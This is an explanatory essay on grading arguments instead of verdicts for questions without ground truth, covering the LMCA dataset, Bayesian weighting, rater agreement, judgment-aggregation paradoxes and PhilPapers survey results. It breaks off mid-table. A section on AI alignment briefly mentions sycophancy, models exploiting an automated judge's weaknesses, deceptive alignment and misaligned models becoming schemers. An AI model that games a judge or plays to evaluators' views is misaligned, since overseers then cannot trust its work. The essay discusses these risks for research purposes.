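# Judging Arguments Instead of Conclusions on Questions Without Ground Truth

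## Questions without an answer key, and what can be scored instead

Nobody can look up whether utilitarianism is the correct moral theory, whether humans have free will or whether a chatbot is conscious, and experts still disagree about these questions. Work on them can be graded by judging arguments instead of conclusions. The grader scores a single argument or objection on how well it holds up against what people have already said, and does not score the verdict (the bottom-line answer, such as "utilitarianism is true"). Philosophy teachers mark essays in roughly this way. The recent interest comes from AI research, particularly from LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), a dataset described in a paper dated September 2025 and posted in July 2026. LMCA consists of positions (statements or arguments), critiques that try to refute them, and expert ratings of the critiques.

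### What makes a question conceptual

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025), the LMCA paper, calls a question conceptual if it has two properties. First, there is no widely accepted method for settling it and no realistically accessible ground truth, meaning a correct answer that people can obtain and use to check other answers. Second, people can still make progress on it by considering and debating arguments. The second property rules out questions like how many hairs Caesar had on his head when he crossed the Rubicon. That answer is inaccessible too, but debate won't bring anyone closer to it.

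The definition excludes mathematics, even unsolved problems. The paper lists the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as an example of a non-conceptual question. The conjecture was still open in September 2025, but mathematicians agreed on what would count as an answer. A proof settles a mathematical question once someone has checked every step, and a computer can do the checking if the proof is written in a formal language such as Lean. The conclusion then stands even if few people ever read the whole proof.

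Empirical questions are messier, but most of them also have an agreed method for answering them. Finding out whether a chemical causes cancer may take decades, and researchers may dispute every study, but they broadly agree on what kind of study would answer the question. Many real topics mix mathematical or empirical questions with conceptual ones. For example, whether a list of axioms for voting rules contains a contradiction is a mathematical question, but which properties a voting rule ought to have is a conceptual one, and so is whether a formal definition of "fair" captures what people mean by the word.

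Some questions without an answer key have correct answers that we can't check, while others may have no correct answer. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, the announcement of an early version of LMCA, includes forecasts of far-future events among conceptual questions. These forecasts have correct answers, but we will learn them too late to use them for scoring. Consciousness is presumably similar, since there may be a fact about whether a given system is conscious but no instrument that detects it. Ethics is harder to place because some philosophers think moral claims are true or false whatever anyone believes, and others think there are no such truths.

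Scoring arguments doesn't require settling whether moral truths exist. It assumes only that graders can't look up the answer when they score. An objection that exposes a contradiction in a moral theory counts against the theory on either view, though someone who denies moral truth will describe the problem differently, perhaps as incoherence in a set of attitudes.

### What goes wrong with marking the verdict

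Suppose an examiner sets the question "Is utilitarianism true?" and marks only the yes or no. If the examiner writes the answer key, candidates earn marks for sharing the examiner's opinion. If a hundred philosophers vote on the key and sixty say no, candidates earn marks for agreeing with the majority, and the other forty philosophers would be marked wrong. The vote may well be evidence about utilitarianism, but an answer key should let us check whether the majority is wrong, and a key based on the majority's view can't. The exam would also give full marks to a candidate who reached the approved answer by a terrible argument, and none to one who made the best case anyone had yet made for the other side.

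Evaluators who have no answer key still have a few options. They can use the majority view among experts as the key, but then they are measuring conformity to that view. They can also check whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that does this, called ACCoRD. A model that gives "A and B" a higher probability than A alone has made a mistake whether or not A is true, but a perfectly consistent set of beliefs can still be entirely false. A further option is to score the arguments instead of the conclusions.

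### The proposal, and utilitarianism as an example

The LMCA paper claims that people can evaluate arguments about conceptual topics, and that on philosophical issues they find this "easier (less contentious and subjective)" than evaluating conclusions. According to the paper, it is easier still when the argument is contextualised, meaning that the rater judges it against a stated background of claims, replies and considerations. The paper adds that it sometimes helps to rate separate dimensions before, or instead of, giving one overall mark. The two most important dimensions in LMCA are centrality and strength, both scored from 0 to 1. Centrality measures how much the position would be weakened if the claims under attack were false, and strength measures how far the critique refutes those claims.

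The remaining claim is that evaluating arguments helps people make progress on verdicts. If this were false, argument scoring would still be a decent way to judge debates, but it would have no bearing on the questions being debated.

Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with an exchange between two invented people, Alice and Bob. Alice proposes utilitarianism as a moral theory, and Bob has two objections.

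One objection to utilitarianism draws on trolley cases. Most people accept diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but most refuse to push a man into its path to save the same five. These intuitive judgements differ even though the consequences are the same, which is awkward for consequentialism, the view that consequences alone determine how good an action is. Utilitarianism is a form of consequentialism, so the objection challenges its foundations.

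Bob's other objection is about infinite utilities. If the universe already contains an infinite amount of well-being, curing someone's illness doesn't change the total, so a theory that ranks actions by the total gives no reason to prefer the cure.

If Alice's opening statement mentions neither infinity nor the trolley case, both objections are sensible replies. If she advocates utilitarianism only for finite settings, the objection from infinity becomes nearly irrelevant, while the trolley objection is as good as before. If she has admitted that her theory gives counterintuitive recommendations and explained why she accepts them, merely describing the trolley case is a weak objection because she has already addressed it. Bob would have to show what is wrong with her explanation. The same critique can deserve different scores depending on what Alice has said, so it can only be scored as a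 response to a particular position.

Scoring the dimensions separately helps here too. The trolley objection is more central than the objection from infinity, but it always relies on an appeal to intuition, whereas Bob can state versions of the infinity objection that are very hard to argue with. Two raters could agree on each of these points while disagreeing about which critique is better overall, and a convinced utilitarian could accept the same points.

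This is a favourable example, though. Both objections are decades old and philosophers already know the usual replies, so they need almost no added context to judge them. A new objection to an unfamiliar position may be harder to assess. Judging the trolley objection also depends partly on the rater's view of utilitarianism, since how much weight such intuitions deserve is a large part of what utilitarians and their critics disagree about. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that the thought experiments a rater finds compelling are often closely related to the conclusion the rater accepts.

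The paper also doesn't claim to have a theory of why any of this should hold. It calls a theoretical justification hard to give and points to everyday evidence instead. Few of the big philosophical debates have ever ended, yet both sides often acknowledge the same arguments as important, and philosophy textbooks mostly teach arguments. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because two philosophers can agree that an argument belongs in the textbook and disagree entirely about whether it succeeds, which is what a strength score is meant to measure. The paper supports its claim that evaluating arguments helps with verdicts by noting that people typically reach philosophical conclusions through arguments. That is true, but it doesn't show that arguments lead them to better conclusions.

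### Who wants argument scores

Most of the demand comes from people who hope that AI systems will help reduce the risks of AI. Cooper and colleagues set out the reasoning in a 2026 post. Training depends heavily on abundant data and reliable feedback, so models tend to be worse at tasks where nobody can verify the result by experiment or proof, including much of the work on AI risk. If models get good at building more powerful AI well before they get good at working out how to govern and align it, their help in reducing the risks will come late.

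The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay on automating alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended) gives the fullest account of why evaluation is the main difficulty. Carlsmith sorts research by how people check it. In "number go up" domains, they can use a clear metric, such as a model's error in predicting internet text. Normal science is harder to check because someone has to judge whether an experiment was well conducted and what its results mean, but Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of doing so, and credits empirical feedback and formal methods like those of mathematics. In conceptual research neither is available, so "you think about it, you argue, you come to a view", and no later result shows whether the view was right. Carlsmith accepts that thinking gives some signal and that philosophy has made progress, but rates the human record of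 evaluating such work as pretty weak because disagreement is so widespread and persistent.

Carlsmith's definition is close to the LMCA one, but it puts more emphasis on which tools are available when someone has to evaluate the work, so a topic can stop being conceptual. For example, deceptive alignment, the idea that a model might behave well in training while pursuing other aims, was once purely theoretical. As models became more capable, researchers could begin to test hypotheses about it.

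According to Carlsmith, evaluation matters for automation in two ways. Developers can train a model directly on the evaluation signal, and even if they don't, they can improve the system by trial and error if they can tell good work from bad. If they can't, they risk sycophancy, where a model plays to the evaluator's existing views, or they don't know what to make of the output. Rewarding a model for matching the evaluator's verdict on a contested question comes close to deliberately training sycophancy, which is another reason to look for something else to reward. Carlsmith still sees some hope, because models were, by Carlsmith's estimate, already better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates, and feedback on an argument doesn't require laboratory experiments. A later essay in the same series, *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, is devoted to AI philosophy.

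*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a post from August 2026, suggests that expert ratings of arguments could help train models on questions where no one can check the answer, much as developers already train chatbots on people's preferences between answers. The post also predicts that models will exploit an automated judge's weaknesses instead of reasoning better.

Philosophers have their own reasons to work at the level of the argument. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) describes Pensatura, a prototype that Graham Clay is developing with Caleb Ontiveros. For each argument, Pensatura records the premises and an explicit claim about how they support the conclusion, which is also open to objection. The aim is to build a growing body of reasoning that decision-makers can use, in which every conclusion stays linked to the reasons for it.

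In *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, the pseudonymous williawa (2026) argues against making AI models better at conceptual reasoning. On williawa's view, current systems are safe in large part because they are weak at this kind of reasoning, and removing that weakness would help somewhat misaligned models become coherent schemers. This objection leaves open whether argument scores measure the skill, and if anything it gives people who share the worry a reason to want it measured well.

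### Terms for judging a score

Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated or made by someone else. A rater who gives the same critique 0.8 on Monday and 0.3 on Friday is unreliable, and unreliable ratings limit what anyone can learn from them. Cooper and colleagues estimate that a model with the best possible judgement would score only about 85 out of 100 on LMCA, because the human ratings it is scored against are noisy.

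Inter-rater agreement is how closely people's ratings match when they rate the same items independently. It is often expressed as a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of ratings rise and fall together. The usual version, Pearson's, doesn't change if one rater's scores are all higher by the same amount. If one rater gives three critiques 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and another gives them 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the correlation is 1, although the raters disagree on every score. The research group Epoch AI reports models' LMCA results as a Pearson correlation with the expert ratings, so a model isn't penalized for rating every critique too high by the same amount.

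For sorting into categories researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck. Suppose two raters each call 80 of 100 critiques bad and 20 good, and they agree on 80 of the 100. That sounds impressive. But two people handing out those labels at random would both say "bad" 64% of the time and both say "good" 4% of the time, so they would agree on 68% by chance. Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the most there could have been:

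κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these raters did much worse than the 80% suggests. Correcting for chance matters most when nearly everything falls into one category, as it would if most of the critiques were bad.

None of these figures measures validity, the degree to which a measurement captures what it is meant to capture. (This is different from logical validity, which means that an argument's conclusion follows from its premises.) If raters all reward fluent prose, they will agree closely, but their scores will measure fluency. On most tests, a researcher can check for this by comparing scores with the right answers. On conceptual questions, the evidence has to be indirect. For instance, a researcher can test whether rewriting a critique in a plainer style changes its score, or whether raters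 are more lenient toward arguments whose conclusions they already believe, a tendency psychologists call belief bias.

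## Why one argument can be easier to judge than a verdict, in theory

Cooper and colleagues point to everyday evidence that arguments are easier to judge than conclusions, but they don't offer a theory of why. Elementary probability provides part of the explanation. A person's verdict on a question depends on everything they believe about it, including what they believed before hearing any arguments. The weight of a single argument is only how much it should change their mind, and two people can agree on that even if they started with very different beliefs.

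### Priors drop out

A prior is the probability someone gives a claim before considering new evidence or a new argument. Medical testing shows how the prior differs from the strength of the evidence. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, a blood test comes back positive for 99% of people who have HIV and 5% of people who don't. If 10% of a patient's risk group has the virus, a positive result raises the patient's probability of having it to 69%. If only 0.1% of the group has it, the same result raises the probability to just 2%. The two patients' doctors would give them very different news but would have no reason to disagree about the test, because a positive result is about 20 times as likely in someone with the virus as in someone without it, whoever the patient is.

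The calculation uses Bayes' theorem, which is simplest in terms of odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.9 gives odds of 9 to 1. Then:

odds afterwards = likelihood ratio × odds beforehand

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The prior affects only the odds before the evidence is considered.

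We can also treat an objection to utilitarianism like a test result. Carla gives utilitarianism a probability of 0.9, Dev gives it 0.1, and both think the objection should divide the odds by three. Carla's odds fall from 9:1 to 3:1, a probability of 0.75. Dev's fall from 1:9 to 1:27, a probability of about 0.04. They agree completely about the objection but still disagree about utilitarianism, with Carla's odds 81 times Dev's both before and after. Their agreement is visible only in the odds, because Carla's probability drops by 15 percentage points and Dev's by 6.

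Enough arguments in one direction would also bring the verdicts together, because strong evidence can outweigh differences in priors. Three more independent objections of the same weight would take Carla down to 0.1, where Dev started, and Dev close to zero. But long-running philosophical questions usually have respectable arguments on both sides, and if these roughly cancel, everyone ends up near where they began.

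The comparison with blood tests is loose, because nobody can count how often people refuse to push a man in front of a trolley in worlds where utilitarianism is true, the way a laboratory can count false positives. Standard probability theory also assumes that people already see every logical consequence of their beliefs, so an ideal reasoner would learn nothing from a purely logical objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article itself counts conceptual arguments, including thought experiments, toward the prior and uses likelihoods only for experiments and observations, partly because a statistical theory or an instrument's known error rate can give everyone the same likelihood.

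The same arithmetic works if "prior" means whatever someone believed before hearing this particular argument. But the likelihood ratio of a philosophical argument is a rater's estimate of how far the argument should move someone, since there is nothing like an error rate to determine it. The case for scoring arguments therefore depends on raters agreeing more closely on these estimates than on verdicts.

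### Errors add up

A verdict also takes many more judgements than a single argument does, and any of them can go wrong. The effect is easier to see in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, because multiplying odds means adding their log-odds. Even odds become 0, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become about 2.2 and −2.2, and an objection that cuts the odds to a third subtracts about 1.1. In log-odds, a rater's verdict is the prior plus the weights of all the arguments.

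Suppose many raters consider a question with ten arguments. Their priors have a standard deviation (roughly, a typical distance from the average) of 2 units, so priors of 0.12 and 0.88 would both be unremarkable. Their weighings of each argument have a standard deviation of 0.5. If the priors and weighings are all independent of one another, their variances, which are the squares of the standard deviations, add up:

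2² + 10 × 0.5² = 6.5

The square root of 6.5 is about 2.5, so the verdicts spread five times as widely as the raters' weighings of any one argument. Most of the spread in verdicts comes from the priors, but even raters with identical priors would reach verdicts with a spread of 1.6, about three times the spread on one argument.

Correlated errors make this worse. If a rater who errs in utilitarianism's favour on one argument tends to do so on the others too, the errors add up instead of partly cancelling. With a correlation of 0.5 between a rater's errors on any two arguments, the spread of verdicts rises from 2.5 to 4.2. Errors can also correlate with the rater's prior, as they would if raters had belief bias. A correlation of only 0.3 between a rater's prior and their error on each argument, with nothing else linking the errors, raises the spread to 3.8.

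A judge who underrates every argument on both sides is less of a problem for a verdict than one who favors a side, because the errors largely cancel. Those errors would still show up clearly in the argument scores, so verdicts are less sensitive than argument scores to some errors.

A small spread also doesn't guarantee high inter-rater agreement as measured by correlation, because correlation depends on how much the arguments really differ. If the arguments' correct weights also have a standard deviation of 0.5, half the variance in each rater's scores is error, and two raters' scores will correlate at only 0.5. If all ten arguments were about equally good, the correlation would be near zero even if raters gave similar scores to every argument. The model predicts only that people will differ less about an argument than about a verdict when both are on the same scale.

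### What context fixes

The question "How strong is the trolley objection?" is incomplete because a likelihood ratio compares two hypotheses, and the question doesn't specify what utilitarianism is being compared with. The hypothesis "utilitarianism is false" covers every rival theory, so raters who use it may have different rivals in mind.

Suppose Carla and Dev agree that there is a 30% chance that most people would refuse to push the man if either utilitarianism or egoism is correct, and a 90% chance if a duty-based theory is correct. Carla thinks that if utilitarianism is wrong, there is a 90% chance that the duty-based theory is right and a 10% chance that egoism is. For Carla, the refusals are therefore 84% likely if utilitarianism is wrong, and the objection multiplies the odds on utilitarianism by 0.30/0.84, or 0.36. Dev reverses those two chances, which makes the refusals only 36%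 likely if utilitarianism is wrong. Dev therefore multiplies the odds by 0.30/0.36, or 0.83, and considers the objection weak.

Carla and Dev agree about what to expect under each theory. They disagree only because they have different priors about the rivals, so the disagreement goes away if they are asked about one specific rival. When they compare utilitarianism with the duty-based theory alone, both get 0.30/0.90, or one third. The same difficulty arises in science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article explains that nobody can work out the overall probability of some evidence while alternative hypotheses remain unspecified, but scientists can still compare specified hypotheses in pairs.

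Context also shows which considerations people have already taken into account. Once Alice has dealt with the trolley case, her odds already account for it, so if Bob repeats it, she has no reason to lower them further. Raters who don't know what Alice has said have to guess, and those who guess differently score different things.

### Priors return through background beliefs

Hypotheses rarely lead to predictions without further assumptions. An astronomer who tests a theory of gravity by measuring a planet's position also relies on assumptions about the telescope. The trolley objection similarly assumes that people's moral reactions are a fairly good guide to moral truth. Someone who accepts this will think the refusals more likely if utilitarianism is false. But someone might think evolution and upbringing would have produced the same reactions whatever the moral truth is. For that person,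 the refusals are equally likely either way, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the objection has no weight.

Utilitarians are more likely than their critics to distrust these reactions, and some do so because they are utilitarians. Their prior then influences their likelihood ratio, even though the formula treats the two as separate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article concludes that if scientists disagreed this widely about likelihoods, it would make "a shambles of the empirical objectivity of that science". Philosophers may be in that position on some questions.

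One remedy is to put the assumption into the question, by asking how strong the objection is if moral reactions are a good guide to moral truth. The legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager (1986), in *Unpacking the Court*, defend such conditional judgements. They distinguish a preference, about which two people can differ without either being wrong, from a judgement, which claims to be right for everyone. Even if all values rest on arbitrary preferences, they argue, "Given my presupposition A, it follows that B" is still a judgement, and people who reject A can assess it. Raters with opposed moral outlooks could therefore agree on whether B follows from A. But if their whole dispute is about A, they will agree only on a step that nobody disputed.

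### When the verdict is easier

In the fifth century BC, Zeno of Elea argued that a runner can never finish a race. He reasoned that the runner must first cover half the distance, then half of what is left, and so on without end, and that nobody can complete an endless series of tasks. His conclusion was easy to reject, because everyone knew that runners do finish races, but it was much harder to say what was wrong with his argument. The usual answer is that infinitely many ever-shorter stretches can add up to a finite distance, which the runner covers in a finite time. Mathematicians made the theory behind that answer rigorous only in the nineteenth century, and some philosophers think the answer still leaves part of the puzzle unsolved.

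The log-odds model can accommodate this case. One person might put the odds that runners finish races at a million to one in favor, and another at a billion to one. Their log-odds differ by almost 7 units, much more than the spreads above, but for practical purposes they agree on the verdict. The advantage of judging arguments depends on priors falling on both sides of even odds, as they do for most disputed philosophical questions.

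G. E. Moore's reply to scepticism is a more serious problem because it concerns a question that philosophers do dispute. The sceptic argues that you don't know you aren't dreaming, and that if you don't know this, you don't know you are standing up, so you don't know you are standing up. Moore accepted the conditional but argued in the opposite direction. He said he knew he was standing up, and therefore knew he wasn't dreaming. Both arguments are logically valid and use the same conditional, and they differ only in their other premise.

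When an argument is valid, its premises can't all be true if its conclusion is false. So the probability that the premises are all true and the probability that the conclusion is false can't add up to more than 1. Suppose someone is 95% confident that the sceptic's premises are all true and 99% confident that they know they are standing up. They have to lower at least one of these confidence levels, but the argument's validity doesn't determine which. A rater has to decide whether the premises or common sense is more credible to tell whether the sceptic has refuted common sense or only shown that a premise is false, and that is very close to deciding the verdict.

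The same choice comes up whenever an objector argues that a theory has an unwelcome consequence. In the trolley case, a utilitarian can accept that one should push the man. Raters can agree that the consequence follows, and on how much of the theory is at stake, even if they disagree about whether it refutes the theory.

People sometimes agree on a verdict because they don't have to agree on the reasons. *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* (List 2006) gives the example of citizens who all accept that human beings have inalienable rights but disagree about where those rights come from. A state that adopted an official account of their source might alienate people who support the rights for other reasons. An assessor who scored these citizens' arguments would find more disagreement than one who asked only for their conclusion.

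Raters who agree on an argument may all be wrong. Suppose the objection that Carla and Dev both weigh at one third rests on a mistake neither has noticed, and should leave the odds unchanged. Both are then wrong by the same amount, so comparing their ratings won't reveal the error. Shared errors also accumulate faster than independent ones. Across ten arguments, independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 in natural log odds give a total with a standard deviation of about 1.6. If every rater leans the same way by 0.5 on each argument, the total error is 5, enough to turn even odds into about 150 to 1. Raters who studied in similar departments and read the same books could easily lean the same way.

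### Why rated arguments do not add up to a verdict

Suppose someone had an accurate weight for every argument anyone has made about utilitarianism. They could multiply the weights together and apply them to a prior, but they would still have to choose the prior. Carla and Dev could use the same weights and reach opposite conclusions because they chose different priors.

They would also be missing the arguments that nobody has thought of yet. This matters less for an old question, where new arguments tend to be variations on familiar ones. For a question that few people have studied, the missing arguments may well outweigh the known ones, and accurate scores for the known ones wouldn't show this. Similarly, if every objection compares utilitarianism with the same few rival theories, the total doesn't show whether a theory nobody has formulated would do better than all of them.

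Multiplying the weights also requires the arguments to be independent, and philosophical arguments often overlap. Besides the trolley case, critics of utilitarianism use the case of a surgeon who could kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. Suppose each case on its own would cut the odds to a third of what they were. If the cases were independent, together they would cut the odds to a ninth and take Carla from 0.9 to 0.5. But both may draw on the same reaction against using a person as a means. If the surgeon case adds nothing to the trolley case, Carla should stop at 0.75. To combine them correctly, she should weigh the trolley case first and then judge how much the surgeon case adds to it, which a score for the surgeon case on its own doesn't measure.

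Whoever collects the arguments can mislead people without misjudging any single argument. If ten arguments each double the odds on a position and ten others each halve them, together they leave the odds unchanged. Someone who collects only the ten unfavourable ones will cut the odds by a factor of 1,024, even if they weigh each one correctly. This can happen without dishonesty, because people look harder for objections to views they dislike. LMCA contains critiques but no supporting arguments, so a total of its scores for a position could only count against that position. If a determined critic spends a year looking for objections and finds only weak ones, that is also mild evidence for the position, but it doesn't appear in the score of any one objection.

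Arguments can also change one another's weight. The claim that evolution shaped our reactions to physical violence is little evidence for or against utilitarianism by itself, but it could greatly weaken the trolley objection. Two pieces of evidence can even settle a question together when neither has any weight alone. For example, if someone tosses two fair coins, learning only that the first landed heads doesn't change the odds that they match, and neither does learning only that the second landed heads. Learning both proves that they match. A rater who scored each fact separately would correctly give each one zero weight, but adding those scores would wrongly give the pair zero weight too.

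There is a practical problem as well, since nobody has an accepted way to convert LMCA's strength and centrality scores into odds.

### When a group judges the premises

Scores usually come from several people, and combining their judgements is difficult even when each person reasons perfectly. Legal scholars noticed this problem in courts and named it the doctrinal paradox. *The Many as One* (Kornhauser and Sager, 2004) illustrates it with three judges deciding a contract case, in which the defendant is liable only if a valid contract existed and the defendant breached it.

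| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge X | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge Y | No | Yes | No |
| Judge Z | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every judge is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The defendant loses if the court votes on the premises and derives the conclusion, but wins if it votes only on the conclusion. *The One and the Many* (Kornhauser and Sager, 1993) recommends that the judges discuss which method suits the case, considering, for example, whether the outcome or the rationale matters more, and then hold a "metavote" to choose one.

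Voting on the claims in an argument can give a different result from voting on its conclusion, even when everyone agrees on the conclusion. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, describe three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety device. They will do it only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee denies a different one of these claims, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each claim has a two-to-one majority, so if the group votes on the claims, it will adopt a plan that every member rejects.

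The opposite happens when any one reason would be enough. In one of List's examples, every legislator wants to protect a natural habitat, one for scientific reasons, another for religious reasons and a third for economic reasons. No reason has majority support, so a vote on the reasons leaves the habitat unprotected. A panel that scored arguments for a popular moral view could likewise reject each argument even though every member accepts the view.

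List and Pettit proved that a better voting rule won't remove the problem. In the version List gives, the rule has to accept any combination of consistent individual judgements, treat all members alike, apply the same method to every proposition, decide every proposition, and produce consistent group judgements. When the propositions are logically connected, as premises and conclusions are, no rule can do all of this for a group of three or more. The group can give up one of the requirements, for instance by leaving contested propositions undecided. List and Pettit point out that it can also keep the majority's conclusion and reject a premise that the majority accepted. This is the same move as Moore's reply, made by a group.

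This result is about yes-or-no judgements. List and Pettit set degrees of confidence aside, so it doesn't apply directly to scores between 0 and 1. If the three judges in the contract case are certain of their answers, their average probabilities are 2/3 for each premise and 1/3 for liability, which are consistent. But nobody could work out the 1/3 from the premise averages alone. Someone who treated the premises as independent would multiply 2/3 by 2/3 and get 4/9. Averaging avoids the contradiction but loses the information about which judges accepted both premises.

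Estimates of how often the paradox arises depend heavily on their assumptions. For two premises and a conclusion that requires both, List finds that the methods disagree in a quarter of all possible combinations of individual judgements as the group grows large. If every possible distribution of opinions is equally likely, the figure is an eighth. But if each member independently has a chance between 50% and 71% of accepting each premise, disagreement becomes almost certain in a large enough group. *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) says it is unclear whether the paradox is a significant concern in practice.

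### Which way of voting finds the truth

When a question has a correct answer, we can ask which method is more likely to reach it. In their 2001 conference paper *Democracy and Argument*, Bovens and Rabinowicz answer this using Condorcet's jury theorem. According to the theorem, if each voter is more likely than not to be right and their errors are independent, a majority is more reliable than any one voter, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows.

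Take a panel of three judges and a conclusion that holds only if two premises are both true. Each judge is right about each premise 70% of the time, whether the premise is true or false. The calculation needs several independence assumptions:

- One judge's errors don't depend on another's.
- A judge's error on one premise doesn't depend on whether that judge is right about the other premise, or on whether the other premise is true.
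- The truth of one premise doesn't depend on the truth of the other.

Each premise also has an even chance of being true, so the four combinations of true and false are equally likely.

The majority is right about a given premise if all three judges are right or exactly two are, which has a probability of 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784. When both premises are true, a panel that votes on each premise gets both right with a probability of 0.784², or 61%. If the panel votes on the conclusion instead, each judge has to get both premises right to vote for it, which happens only 0.7² = 49% of the time. A majority of three such judges is right 48.5% of the time, slightly less often than a single judge.

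When at least one premise is false, voting on the conclusion does better:

| Premises that are true | Voting by premise | Voting on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 61% | 49% |
| One of the two | 83% | 89% |
| Neither | 95% | 98% |
| Average of the four cases | 81% | 81% |

The averages are nearly identical, but the two methods differ in how often they are right for the right reasons, which Bovens and Rabinowicz also calculate. If one premise is false, a judge can be wrong about both premises and still correctly reject the conclusion. For this panel, voting by premise gets both premises right 61% of the time in every case. When the panel votes on the conclusion, a majority of judges are each right about both premises only 49% of the time. Voting by premise can't do worse by this standard, whatever the numbers, because whenever a majority of judges are each right about both premises,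 a majority is also right about each premise.

This is the best formal support in the voting literature for judging parts before wholes, but how much it matters depends on what people want from the panel. Someone who has to act on the answer may not care how the panel reached it, while someone who wants to build on the reasoning or challenge it will care a great deal. Bovens and Rabinowicz mention a related argument from Pettit's work on democracy, that a group voting on premises makes its reasons public, so citizens can contest the decision by attacking those reasons.

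The tie at 81% also depends on each premise being as likely to be true as false. If each premise is true only 20% of the time, voting on the conclusion is right 93% of the time and voting by premise 90%. If each is true 80% of the time, voting on the conclusion is right 63% of the time and voting by premise 70%. Bovens and Rabinowicz find that voting on the conclusion generally does better with small panels, less competent judges and premises that are unlikely to be true, and voting by premise does better otherwise.

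A useless procedure can score well on this sort of average, so List objects to it. If each premise is true 20% of the time, both are true in 4% of cases. A panel that rejected every conclusion would then be right 96% of the time and beat both methods. List prefers to report separately how often a panel accepts true conclusions and how often it rejects false ones. These separate rates show the weakness of voting on the conclusion even in the balanced example, where it misses more than half of the true conclusions.

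Larger panels widen the gap. With 101 judges, voting by premise is almost certain to be right in all four cases. Voting on the conclusion becomes just as reliable when a premise is false, but when both are true, its chance of failure approaches 100% as the panel grows, because each judge is right only 49% of the time. The decline is slow because 49% is so close to half. A panel of 101 would still be right about 42% of the time, and it would take around 10,000 judges to bring that down to 2%. If judges are right more than 71% of the time on each premise, a typical judge will probably get both right, and large panels succeed by either method. This threshold rises to 79% for three premises and 84% for four, so voting on the conclusion is riskier for long arguments.

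All this assumes that people judge premises better than conclusions, and List describes cases where they don't. In one, a board has to decide whether a space shuttle is safe, which it is only if every component works. Each expert will probably notice when something is wrong, but probably won't identify the faulty component. When a component is faulty, most of the experts will correctly say that the shuttle is unsafe, but they will blame different components. No component gets a majority against it, so a board that votes on the components will declare the shuttle safe. Similarly, a panel that voted on each step of Zeno's argument could end up denying that runners finish races, because everyone would know that some step was wrong but too few would object to the same one.

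The outcome can also depend on how someone divides an argument into premises. Bovens and Rabinowicz imagine a group in which a majority rejects each of four claims, A, B, C and D, but a majority accepts "A or B" and a majority accepts "C or D". The group has to decide whether both either-or statements are true. It will say no if it votes on the four claims and yes if it votes on the two either-or statements. A judge can also manipulate a vote on premises by voting against one they believe in order to block the conclusion. Similarly, a rater who dislikes a position can inflate the score of an objection to it.

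The results also depend on the independence assumptions. If all three judges always make the same mistakes, the panel is no better than one judge, and either method reaches the conclusion 49% of the time when both premises are true. If the judges are independent of one another but each is either right about both premises or wrong about both, the methods always agree, and they reach the conclusion 78% of the time when both premises are true. Both kinds of dependence seem likely among philosophers, since colleagues influence one another and a person's views on related premises tend to come from the same general outlook.

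For conceptual questions, though, the 70% figure is the hardest assumption to defend. It assumes that each premise has a correct answer, which some philosophers deny for moral claims. It also assumes that the judges are right more than half the time. If they were right only 40% of the time on each premise, a large enough panel voting by premise would almost certainly get both premises wrong. A medical board can check its members' past diagnoses to see how often they were right, but a panel of philosophers has no such record without ground truth.

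## What surveys show about agreement among philosophers

The case for scoring arguments depends on the assumption that philosophers agree more about individual arguments than about conclusions. Researchers have measured agreement about conclusions in detail, mainly through the PhilPapers surveys, which David Bourget and David Chalmers ran in 2009 and 2020. They have far less data on agreement about arguments, and most claims about it are based on philosophers' impressions of their own field.

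### Verdicts in 2009 and 2020

Bourget and Chalmers sent the 2009 survey to about 2,000 philosophers at 99 leading departments, and 47% replied. Each of the 30 questions came with two to four answers, such as "theism" and "atheism". Respondents could accept an answer, lean toward it or give one of several "other" replies. Chalmers reports in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014) that the leading answer had less than 60% support on 23 of the 30 questions. The only view with more than 80% support was that there is an external world and scepticism about it is mistaken.

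The figure of 23 makes philosophers look somewhat more divided than they were, because the percentages include everyone who answered "other". Some of them had a definite view, such as that the question has no factual answer, but others didn't know the topic. Without those replies, the leading answer had more than 60% on 17 of the 30 questions.

For the 2020 survey, Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers from a much wider range of departments, and 1,785 of them (23%) completed it. Everyone received the same 40 of the survey's 100 questions, plus ten chosen at random from the rest, and could choose to answer more.

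Two questions show how little changed. In Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would also take an open box containing $1,000. You have to decide whether to take one box or both. The question on normative ethics asks whether morality is mainly about duties (deontology), consequences (consequentialism) or character (virtue ethics). The table compares similar groups of leading departments:

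| | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| **Newcomb's problem** | | |
| Two boxes | 31.4% | 31.2% |
| One box | 21.3% | 20.1% |
| Other | 47.3% | 48.7% |
| **Normative ethics** | | |
| Deontology | 25.9% | 22.5% |
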